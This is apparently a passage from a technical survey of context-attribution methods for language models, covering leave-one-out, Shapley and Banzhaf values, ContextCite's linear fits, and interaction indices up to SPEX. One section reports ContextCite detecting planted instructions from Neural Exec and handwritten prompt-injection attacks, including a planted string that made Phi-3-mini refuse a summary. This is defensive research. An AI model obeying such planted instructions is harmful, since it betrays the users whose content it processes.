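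Leave-one-out scores of zero are easy to misread as a sign that the model answered from memory. Trinh and colleagues adapt leave-one-out to judge whether the model took a source's information from the context or already had it as in-weight knowledge. They measure how much the log-probability falls when each source is removed, replace negative scores with zero, and divide each score by the total. They label a source "in-weight" if its share is below 1/n, and label every source "in-weight" if no score is positive. In an existence game with m of 2 or more, all the leave-one-out scores are zero, so this rule would label every source "in-weight" even though the model cannot give the answer without the documents.

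Knowledge from training acts much like an extra copy of the passage that nobody can delete. Abbas and colleagues cite both kinds of redundancy to explain why leave-one-out was only modestly better than chance at telling remembered claims from claims taken from the context.

The same problem arises when the contributors are language-model agents, which are model calls with assigned roles that together produce one answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) has an example in which three agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any non-empty group earns the full 14, so this is an existence game with m = 3, multiplied by 14. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3, and leave-one-out gives each agent 14 − 14 = 0. By the formulas above, the single-text score would be 14 each, or 42 in total, and the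 Banzhaf value would be 3.5 each.

They also report a less extreme case from their experiments, in which agents A, B and C have Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. If C never contributes, these scores are possible only if A earns 6 points alone, B earns 14 alone, and the two together earn 14. All of A's points would then overlap with B's, so the case seems to involve redundancy, although they present it as a failure of leave-one-out without redundancy. Joint need would instead have raised the leave-one-out scores above the Shapley values, as it does for each member of a unanimity game.

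### Why the Shapley and Banzhaf values cannot separate the games

The equal entries in the table follow from duality. In the dual game v*(U) = v(N) − v(N∖U), the marginal contribution of i to U is

v*(U ∪ {i}) − v*(U) = v(N∖U) − v(N∖(U ∪ {i}))

The right-hand side is the marginal contribution of i, in the original game, to the set of all sources except i and the members of U. If U has s members, this set has n − 1 − s. The dual therefore has the same marginal contributions as the original game, but each one moves from a set of size s to a set of size n − 1 − s.

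The Shapley and Banzhaf values give a set of size s and a set of size n − 1 − s the same weight, so they assign a source the same score in a game and in its dual. The existence game is the dual of the unanimity game with the same T*, so neither value distinguishes the two. If v(∅) = 0, a source's leave-one-out score in a game equals its single-text score in the dual, and vice versa.

This symmetry can be desirable in voting. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) treats it as an axiom called self-duality, under which a voter's power is the same whether we measure it by the ability to pass proposals or to block them. For yes-or-no games, the Shapley value is the only value that satisfies this axiom and four others. But an investigator fixing a bad answer needs to know whether deleting one passage will be enough. If the aim is only to list the members of T*, self-duality does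 no harm, since both values are positive for every member and zero for every other source.

The problem also affects sources with unequal roles. In a medical example from Jiang and colleagues, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agent A extracts the patient's signs and symptoms and agent B infers the diagnosis from them, while agent C gets the diagnosis directly from the original record. The points therefore require (A and B) or C, and the Shapley values are 5/3 for A, 5/3 for B and 20/3 for C. The dual form, C and (A or B), has the same values. The Beastie Boys question also has this dual form if the context has one song passage, with the Shins passage as C. A source that receives two thirds of the total score may therefore be either sufficient on its own or necessary.

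A score with unequal weights can distinguish the two games. Suppose we keep each source other than i independently with probability p and average the marginal contribution of i. A member of T* then scores pᵐ⁻¹ in a unanimity game and (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ in an existence game. Setting p = 1 gives leave-one-out, p = 0 gives the single-text score when v(∅) = 0, and p = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value. Averaging over all p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. With p = 0.8 and m = 2, a member of T* scores 0.8 in the unanimity game and 0.2 in the existence game.

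The score of one source is still ambiguous. At p = 0.8, a score of about 0.2 could come from an existence game with two responsible sources or a unanimity game with eight, and we would have to count the sources with that score to tell which. *Beta Shapley* (2021) favors unequal weights for a different reason. It gives more weight to small sets because they should better capture the effect of a single training example.

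### Combining leave-one-out and single-text scores

On the exact-match scale with v(∅) = 0, a leave-one-out score of 1 means that a source is necessary, and a single-text score of 1 means that it is sufficient. If we know that the output follows one of the two games, we can use these scores to identify the game and every member of T*. Sources that score 1 only on leave-one-out are members of T* in a unanimity game, and sources that score 1 only on single-text are members of T* in an existence game. A source that scores 1 on both is the only member of T*, and a source that scores 0 on both is irrelevant. Computing the scores for all n sources takes 2n + 2 runs, including one each for the full and empty contexts.

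Outside the two games, two zeros don't always mean that a passage is irrelevant. In the mixed form (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄), no passage is necessary or sufficient by itself, so all four have leave-one-out and single-text scores of 0, the same as irrelevant passages.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values do detect them. T₁ makes a difference to U when U contains T₂ but not both T₃ and T₄. Three of the eight subsets of {T₂, T₃, T₄} qualify: {T₂}, {T₂, T₃} and {T₂, T₄}, so the Banzhaf value is 3/8. In the Shapley formula with n = 4, each of these sets has weight 1/12, which gives 3/12 = 1/4. By symmetry, the other three passages have the same scores.

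These values show that the output depends on all four passages, but not how it depends on them in combination. The output could depend on four sources in three other ways that give every source the same four scores: 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/8.

| Dependence | v({T₁, T₂}) | v({T₁, T₃}) | Fewest deletions that destroy the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (T₁ or T₂) and (T₃ or T₄) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
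| Any two of the four | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Any three of the four | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Testing just two pairs of sources would distinguish all four cases, which is one motivation for scoring pairs as well as single sources.

When every leave-one-out and single-text score is zero but v(N) = 1 and v(∅) = 0, the experimenter is at least warned that something in the context must matter and that the output fits neither of the two games. With other mixed forms, the experimenter gets no such warning. Suppose T₁ says that Alice is taller than Bob, T₂ says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and T₃ and T₄ both say that Charlie is taller than Dana. The model concludes that Alice is taller than Dana.

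T₁ and T₂ score 1 on leave-one-out and 0 on single-text, while T₃ and T₄ score 0 on both. A unanimity game with T* = {T₁, T₂} would give the same scores. One more run, with only T₁ and T₂ in the context, rules out that game because the model does not produce the answer. The Shapley values are 5/12 each for T₁ and T₂ and 1/12 each for T₃ and T₄, so each copy of the duplicated fact gets a low but nonzero score.

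### The Shapley axioms and attribution

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only score that satisfies four axioms, which *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) restates. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Symmetry requires equal scores for two sources that make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a source that never changes v. Additivity requires a source's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each game. As *Explaining by Removing* points out, all four scores in this section satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity (with v(∅) subtracted from the single-text score), but only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency.

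The proof of uniqueness relies on unanimity games. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives zero to every source outside T*, symmetry gives the m members of T* equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each member gets 1/m. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so additivity, in its usual linear form, determines the scores in every other game. For the pair of *Andor* passages, v = u_{T₁} + u_{T₂} − u_{T₁,T₂}, and T₁ gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

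The first three axioms (efficiency, symmetry and dummy) also determine the scores in the existence game, by the same reasoning, and again give each member of T* 1/m. Any score that satisfies these three axioms therefore gives the members of T* the same score in both games, even without additivity. A method that gives one score per source must violate at least one of the three to distinguish joint need from redundancy. Leave-one-out violates efficiency, because when m is at least 2, its scores add up to m in a unanimity game and to 0 in an existence game. The Banzhaf value also violates efficiency, but it still gives the same scores in both games because it is self-dual.

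The dummy axiom suits attribution because a document that never affects the output should get no credit for it. An investigator also needs the converse, that a score of zero means the document has no effect. The Shapley and Banzhaf values guarantee this when dependence is monotone, but leave-one-out and the single-text score do not. If some sources suppress the output, a document's positive and negative contributions can cancel to zero. In the delayed-release example, the Shapley values are 5/6 for the date, −1/6 for the report of a delay, and 1/3 for the correction. The leave-one-out and single-text scores for the report of a delay are zero.

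Symmetry is reasonable for two passages that are interchangeable under deletion. But the model may have copied the date from only one of them in the original run, and comparing v values cannot show which. The axiom applies only when two sources make identical contributions, so a method can still give more credit to the better of two overlapping sources. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources of search answers, gives more credit to the more relevant one.

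Whether additivity is justified depends on the scale. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so additivity lets us score a source for each token and add up the results, as Randl and colleagues do for documents. On the exact-match scale, a long output matches only if all its parts match, so v is a product of the parts' values instead of a sum.

The sum of two yes-or-no games can equal 2, in which case it is no longer a yes-or-no game. Abe describes the replacement that Pradeep Dubey proposed in 1975, the transfer axiom, which requires a source's scores for "v or w" and "v and w" to have the same sum as its scores for v and w. Let v need only T₁ and w need only T₂. T₁'s scores in the existence game (v or w) and the unanimity game (v and w) must then add up to 1. All four scores satisfy the axiom, so with two passages, a score that gives T₁ more credit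 under redundancy must give it equally less under joint need. Leave-one-out splits the total as 0 and 1, the single-text score as 1 and 0, and the two self-dual values as 1/2 and 1/2.

Efficiency is the most disputed of the four. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) and *Beta Shapley*, both about valuing training data, argue that many uses need only a ranking, which stays the same if we multiply all the scores by a positive constant. Finding the documents behind an answer often needs only a ranking too. Randl and colleagues, who call the property additivity, favor it because it puts the scores of different methods on the same scale, and because any gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output measures the error of an approximation.

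A drawback of efficiency is that each score shrinks as copies accumulate. If five planted passages each suffice for a wrong answer, each has a Shapley value of 0.2, and a fixed cut-off of 0.25 misses them all. A fixed cut-off is even less useful with the Banzhaf value, which is only 0.0625 for each passage. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) includes a diagnostic that measures whether attribution splits across redundant copies or stays concentrated on one.

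The Banzhaf value has a different property in place of efficiency. If we merge two sources into one, the merged source's score equals the sum of their separate scores. Suppose an article and three other sources all state the *Andor* date. The article's Shapley value is 1/4. If we cut it into two passages that each state the date, m rises to 5 and the two passages' Shapley values sum to 2/5. The article's Banzhaf value is 1/8, and the two passages' Banzhaf values also sum to 1/8. With the Shapley value, a document's share of the credit can therefore depend on how finely we divide it.

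## How well does a linear fit to random deletions work?

Computing exact Banzhaf values requires evaluating v on all 2ⁿ subsets, which is infeasible for a context of a hundred sentences. In the 2024 paper that named the task of context attribution, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite, which instead runs the model on a few dozen random subsets. It then fits a linear formula to the results and uses the coefficients as scores.

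### ContextCite step by step

The method starts from an output that the model has already written and a context divided into n sources, usually sentences.

1. Toss a fair coin for each source and delete the sources that come up tails, so that every subset is equally likely.
2. Run the model on the remaining context and record the probability p that it gives to the original output. Convert p to the logit, y = log(p/(1−p)).
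3. Repeat this for J random subsets. The experiments used 32, 64, 128 or 256.
4. Fit the formula ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where xᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is absent.
5. Report wᵢ as the score of source i.

The formula is a surrogate model, a simple function that predicts v from which sources are present. It assumes each source adds a fixed amount to the logit, whatever else is in the context. A weight of 2, for example, means adding the source multiplies the odds of the output by e², or about 7.4.

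The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1990s. LASSO chooses b and the weights to minimise

(1/J) Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a source that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the penalty parameter at 0.01 throughout.

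In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and the fit uses 32 ablations. The fit gives most of the weight to two sentences. The measured logits fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing these two sentences, and removing both lowers the logit by about the sum of their separate effects.

The 32 extra runs can happen in parallel and can be reused for every statement in the output. The approach comes from older methods for explaining classifiers, which differ mainly in how they weight each ablation in the fit. LIME gives more weight to ablations close to the full input. Kernel SHAP gives an ablation that keeps s of the n sources a weight of (n−1)/[C(n,s) × s(n−s)], where C(n,s) is the number of subsets of size s, and its fitted coefficients estimate Shapley values. ContextCite weights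 all ablations equally, which leads to the Banzhaf value, as shown below.

### Why 32 ablations can serve 98 sentences

Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights and an intercept from 32 measurements, because infinitely many choices of weights fit the measurements perfectly. LASSO also penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which usually identifies the right sentences if only a few matter.

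Random deletion makes those sentences easy to recognise. Across 32 ablations, each sentence has its own random pattern of presence and absence. A second sentence has only a 0.35% chance of matching that pattern in 24 or more of the 32, so a close match is unlikely even among 97 other sentences. When the logit rises and falls with one sentence's pattern, few other sentences can explain it as well.

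Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a sparse regression theorem showing that the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to s log n, where n is the number of sources in the context and s is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences raises s log n by only 15%, while doubling s doubles it. The theorem assumes that the logit is a linear function plus noise. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* notes that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy for real language models and can fail when parts of the context interact.

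To test whether only a few sources matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted each sentence separately and called it relevant if the probability of a statement changed by a factor of at least two. They usually found only a few relevant sentences, both in news summaries and in questions about Wikipedia articles. This count misses sentences whose facts are repeated elsewhere, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place. LASSO also predicted the effects of new ablations better than ordinary least squares did.

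Attribution is harder for single words than for sentences because a statement can depend on many words, and those words depend strongly on one another. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods when each word was a source, but its predictions were less accurate than for sentences.

### Two measures of quality

The top-k log-probability drop tests whether the highest-scoring sources matter. It is the fall in the log-probability of the output when we delete the k sources with the highest scores:

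log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. We draw a new set of random ablations and predict the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the measured probabilities. It is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the right order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because only the order matters, neither the intercept b nor the choice between probability and logit affects the LDS.

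Both measures can be misleading in the idealised games. In an existence game with m = 5, a method that ranks the five responsible sources first still gets a top-3 drop of zero, because two copies remain. In a unanimity game, deleting one member of T* destroys the output, so a method can get a large top-1 drop without finding the others.

### Results from 2024

The main evaluation tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. In TyDi QA, the context is a whole Wikipedia article, with 166 sentences on average and 872 at most. The task in CNN DailyMail is to summarize a news article.

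Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four other ways of scoring sentences:

- the leave-one-out score;
- the average attention that the model pays to the sentence;
- the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output's log-probability is to small changes in the sentence's internal representation;
- the similarity in meaning between the sentence and the statement.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both measures, and more ablations improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Results were similar in additional tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B. When k = 1, no method can beat exact leave-one-out on the drop, since it picks the sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop. But leave-one-out needs about 166 runs for an average TyDi QA article.

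ContextCite also found planted instructions. It gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 contexts where an attack called Neural Exec had succeeded against Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of a similarly small set of attacks found by automatic search. Each context had one planted passage, so these tests are close to the m = 1 case, where a linear formula can fit perfectly.

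One of the misses may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained a string planted to make it refuse. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused when the planted string was left out.

### Later comparisons

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using the linear fit with many ablations as the standard for a method that needs less computation. The new method predicts the effects of deletion from the model's attention, and it performed comparably to the linear fit without new ablations for each output. Training it took about as much computation as 64,000 model runs, the number needed to apply ContextCite with 32 ablations to each of 2,000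 outputs.

Comparisons with Shapley estimates have given conflicting results. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) gave each method the same number of model runs and reported the opposite. Its bandit method uses early results to decide which sources to test next. The figures below, from three of the paper's comparisons, show how much average log-likelihood fell after the top sources were deleted.

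| Sources deleted | Bandit method | SHAP | ContextCite | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 0.442 | 0.393 | 0.365 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.719 | 0.269 |

ContextCite does far better than chance in every row, but the ranking of the better methods seems to depend on the implementation and the number of runs. The same paper notes as a practical drawback that ContextCite needs access to the model's probabilities.

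In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using the three datasets from the 2024 evaluation. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of model and dataset, between 0.77 and 0.97. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, had a larger top-1 drop than ContextCite in all six tests on the Qwen models. Trinh and colleagues argue that such measures favor methods built on the same deletions. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effects of random ablations, which ContextCite is trained to do, and the top-1 drop is a leave-one-out test.

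A high LDS is still useful evidence, though that objection limits what it can prove. An LDS of 0.97 means that adding up the scores ranks random ablations almost perfectly, so the linear form describes those examples well. But we can't tell from it how well the scores predict the output in the rare ablations that remove every copy of a fact.

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the circularity by using human annotations as the standard. It studies classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed answers without writing any text, and measures how often the top-scoring unit of a document was one that annotators had marked as evidence. The results below cover 3,279 questions and four models trained for such decisions.

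| Method | Ablations per question | Top unit is marked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 128 | 82–87% |
| Leave-one-out | One per unit, about 37 on average | 75–80% |
| LIME | 32 | 73–79% |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 57–63% |

ContextCite used four times as many ablations as LIME and Kernel SHAP, which probably explains part of its lead. Human annotations also measure corroborative attribution, so a method can score lower for correctly identifying that the model relied on the wrong sentence. Cheng and colleagues trained an attention-based predictor that did better than ContextCite on three of the four models and was 68 to 88 times faster on the models built from Gemma.

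### The linear fit in the two games

For the unanimity and existence games, we can calculate exactly how good a linear fit can be. The derivation below is our own illustration, and it assumes unlimited ablations, no LASSO penalty and a yes-or-no value function v.

Each xᵢ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. Because the coin tosses are independent, the least-squares weight of source i does not depend on the other weights:

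wᵢ = Cov(v, xᵢ) / Var(xᵢ)

The covariance is a quarter of the difference between the average of v with source i present and its average with source i absent. Dividing by 1/4 leaves

wᵢ = (average v when i is present) − (average v when i is absent)

Both averages cover the same equally likely subsets of the other sources, so their difference is the average marginal contribution of i over those subsets, which is the Banzhaf value. In both games, each member of T* gets a weight of 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ and every other source gets 0.

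We can now compare the variance of the linear prediction with the variance of v. The prediction is a sum of independent terms wᵢxᵢ, each with variance wᵢ²/4, so the m members of T* give it a total variance of

m × (1/4ᵐ⁻¹) × (1/4) = m/4ᵐ

In a unanimity game, v is 1 only when all m sources survive the coin tosses, which has probability 1/2ᵐ. In an existence game, v is 0 only when all m are deleted, which has the same probability. The variance of v in both cases is

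(1/2ᵐ) × (1 − 1/2ᵐ) = (2ᵐ − 1)/4ᵐ

The share of variance explained is the first variance divided by the second, m/(2ᵐ − 1). The table also shows the LDS of a method that identifies T* perfectly, giving equal scores to its members and zero to all other sources.

| m | Weight of each member of T* | Variance explained | LDS of perfect scores | Frequency of the rarer result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |
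| 2 | 1/2 | 67% | 0.82 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 43% | 0.61 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 16% | 0.31 | 1 in 32 |

The scores can be right even when the fit is poor. With m = 5, the least-squares weights are positive for exactly the right five sources and zero for the rest, although the formula explains only 16% of the variance. But the formula fails to predict what a particular deletion will do.

With m = 2, the fitted formula is −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 in the unanimity game and 1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 in the existence game. Only the intercept differs, and ContextCite does not return it. A surrogate with an interaction term for the pair would fit both games exactly.

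A linear fit explains the same share of variance on the logit scale if the logit takes only two values, one with the output and one without. Real logits vary more gradually, which can make the linear form work better. Suppose that each of two passages adds 5 to the logit. The probability of the output then depends on the logit without either passage, as follows.

| Passages present | Probability if the logit starts at −8 | Probability if it starts at −2 |
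|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03% | 12% |
| One | 5% | 95% |
| Both | 88% | 99.97% |

The middle column looks much like a unanimity game and the last column much like an existence game, but the linear formula is exact in both, with weights of 5 and 5. A near-perfect fit is therefore possible whether the answer needs both passages or only one.

### When random deletions rarely change the output

The derivation assumed unlimited ablations. With a realistic number, sources that repeat one another may never all be deleted together. If five sources each suffice for the output, only one random ablation in 32 deletes all five. A set of 64 ablations contains two such cases on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. With 32 ablations, the chance of none is 36%. If there are none, the output survives every ablation, and LASSO sets all the weights to zero.

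Two informative cases are also too few to identify the five sources. In a context of 98 sentences, each of the 93 irrelevant ones has a one-in-four chance of being absent in both cases. About 23 of them will be, and comparing runs with and without each sentence will give them roughly the same scores as the five sources. It takes seven informative cases, or about 224 ablations, to bring the expected number of such irrelevant sentences below one.

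A unanimity game with m = 5 has the opposite problem, because only one ablation in 32 keeps all five sources. Changing the deletion rate can help with one game but makes the other worse. If we keep each source with a probability of 20% instead of 50%, about a third of the ablations delete all five copies in the existence game, but only about one in 3,000 keeps all five sources in the unanimity game. An experimenter would therefore have to know the pattern of dependence before choosing the best rate for measuring it.

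### Limits and the held-out check

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear form to fail when many sources contain the same information. This may have happened in one of their randomly chosen examples, where Llama-3-8B was given a Wikipedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin. The model generated a statement that he represented the Liberal Party, but no sentence in the article scores above 0.04. The fact may appear several times in the article, or the model may have learned it in training.

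The fit can also miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one, because the earlier statement stays in place during the ablation. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", deleting the source of the birth year has little effect on the second sentence.

This problem can span many turns of a conversation. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim traces back to the health reason the customer gave and to an insurance field in an earlier database result. Single-pass attribution instead gave the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation and does not mention insurance.

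Their remedy is to find the turns behind a claim, then attribute each of those turns in the same way until the procedure reaches something the user or the system supplied. With attention-based scoring on four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. The procedure worked nearly as well with a scorer based on ContextCite's deletions as with average attention. Language models produced the reference answers for this test, and humans checked a sample, so the figures measure agreement with those answers and not what actually caused the model's claims.

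Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Leave-one-out causes this misreading in only one of its runs, but random ablation deletes any given sentence half the time.

They advise leaving a few ablations out of the fit and using the LDS or a similar measure to see how well the surrogate predicts them. This is a sensible test for most errors, but it has the same sampling problem as the fit. With five interchangeable sources, there is a 60% chance that none of 16 held-out ablations removes all five. A surrogate that predicts no change at all would then appear correct.

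Running the model once with no context reveals that mistake, because the surrogate predicts that the output will survive and the output disappears. When the output requires all five sources, the original run with the full context can reveal the surrogate's error. If no random ablation kept all five, the surrogate predicts that the output will not appear with the full context, although the model produced it in that run.

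## How can joint need be told apart from redundancy?

Two passages get the same Shapley values, Banzhaf values and linear-fit weights whether an answer needs them together or they repeat each other. To tell these cases apart, we have to measure the interaction between the passages, which is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain.

### The interaction of two sources

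If a context contains only two relevant sources, their interaction is

I(1,2) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the height example and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the release-date example. It is zero if adding the second source has the same effect with or without the first (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*).

An investigator who already suspects two particular passages needs only four runs of the model. The result can depend on what else is in the context, however. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define the interaction in the presence of a set U of other sources:

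Δ₁₂v(U) = v(U ∪ {1,2}) − v(U ∪ {1}) − v(U ∪ {2}) + v(U)

If the answer needs all of T₁, T₂ and T₃, the interaction of T₁ and T₂ is 1 when T₃ is present and 0 when it is absent. If any one of the three suffices, the interaction is 0 when T₃ is present and −1 when it is absent. Testing a pair by deleting it from the full context would therefore miss the redundancy, and testing it in an otherwise empty context would miss the joint need.

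Averaging over all sets U avoids both errors. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every U equally, while the Shapley interaction index takes U to be the sources that come before the pair in a random order, with the pair treated as one source. In a unanimity game, two members of T* have a Banzhaf interaction of 1/2ᵐ⁻² and a Shapley interaction of 1/(m − 1). In an existence game, the values are the same but negative.

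The signs are opposite because the two games are duals, and taking the dual reverses the sign of a pair's interaction:

Δ₁₂v*(U) = −Δ₁₂v(N∖(U ∪ {1,2}))

Pair scores can also separate the four forms of dependence on four sources that had identical single-source scores. The Banzhaf interactions are as follows.

| Dependence | T₁ with T₂ | T₁ with T₃ |
|---|---|---|
| (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
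| (T₁ or T₂) and (T₃ or T₄) | −3/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two of the four | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Any three of the four | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the first row, T₁ and T₂ complete each other, while T₁ and T₃ belong to competing routes to the same answer.

### Harsanyi dividends

The same idea extends to sets of any size. The Harsanyi dividend of a set S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over all subsets L of S

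The calculation is also called the Möbius transform. For two sources, it gives their interaction when the context contains no other sources. The dividends are the weights in Shapley's decomposition of a game into unanimity games, so v(U) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of U.

A unanimity game has one non-zero dividend, a(T*) = 1. In an existence game, all 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty subsets of T* have non-zero dividends, which are 1 for subsets of odd size and −1 for subsets of even size. With m = 3, each single source has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the triple has 1. The dividends sum to v = 1 for one source, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for two, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 for all three.

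Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, treat the dividend as the effect of an "and" relationship. Their example is "take it easy", where the three words mean "calm down" only together. For words such as "boring" and "disappointing" in a film review, either of which signals a bad opinion, they define a matching "or" effect:

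a_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N∖L), for non-empty S

This is the dividend of S in the dual game, so an existence game has a single "or" effect, just as a unanimity game has a single "and" effect. Li and Zhang split v into an "and" part and an "or" part, choosing the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects. Their procedure needs v on all 2ⁿ subsets, so it works only for short inputs.

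*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) proves that the dividends reproduce a network's output on every masked version of its input. The same is true of any function, because 2ⁿ dividends are another way of writing 2ⁿ values, so the proof is not evidence that a model reasons by combining those sets. Whether only a few dividends are large is an empirical question.

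The dividends of large sets are hard to measure. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) warns that a little noise in the output can change them considerably. The dividend of five sources adds and subtracts 32 values of v. If each value has an independent error of typical size σ, the dividend has a typical error of about 5.7σ.

### The Fourier form

The Fourier transform of v uses plus and minus signs in a different way. Its coefficients are

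F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ U| v(U), summed over all subsets U of N

and they give back v through v(U) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ U| F(S). Each coefficient averages over every context, so independent errors partly cancel. Here are both transforms for m = 3.

| Set of sources | Dividend, unanimity | Dividend, existence | Fourier, unanimity | Fourier, existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
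| Each single source | 0 | 1 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Each pair | 0 | −1 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

In the Fourier form, both games need 2ᵐ terms. Their single-source terms are equal, because multiplying these terms by −2 gives the Banzhaf values, which are the same for both games. Their pair terms have opposite signs, and multiplying these by 4 gives the Banzhaf interactions. Their triple terms are equal. In general, a game and its dual can differ only in the terms for sets of even size.

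The coefficient of the empty set is the average of v over all contexts. If we know that the output follows one of the two games and that m is at least 2, this average is enough to tell which, because random deletions leave the output intact less than half the time in a unanimity game and more than half the time in an existence game.

### Indices that stop at pairs

Faith-Shap and the Shapley-Taylor index are alternatives that score sets of sources only up to a chosen size, often pairs. Both satisfy an extended efficiency axiom, so when the limit is pairs, the scores for single sources and pairs add up to v(N) − v(∅). They differ in how they distribute the effects of larger sets. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns each source its single-text score minus v(∅) and divides the rest of the total among the pairs. Faith-Shap fits v as closely as possible with single-source and pair terms, using weights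 on the contexts similar to those that produce the Shapley value.

| Index, for m = 3 | Single, unanimity | Single, existence | Pair, unanimity | Pair, existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The three indices give each pair a score of the same sign. The single-source scores are harder to interpret on their own. For example, Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to a document that the answer requires, because the fit has to offset pair terms that are too large when only two of the three documents are present.

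These methods score every set of sources up to the chosen size. A context with 64 sources has 2,016 pairs, 41,664 triples and about 7.6 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of such methods at about 20 inputs, although it reports running some pairwise versions on up to 63.

### How SPEX searches for interactions

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and searching for those. It has four steps.

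1. **Choosing the contexts.** Imagine b switches, with each source wired to a random selection of them. A source is present when an odd number of its switches are on. Trying every setting of the switches takes 2ᵇ runs of the model, which is 256 for b = 8.
2. **Letting coefficients collide.** A Fourier transform of the 256 results gives 256 numbers, or bins. Each bin holds the sum of a great many of the original coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient, but its value does not reveal which set of sources it belongs to.
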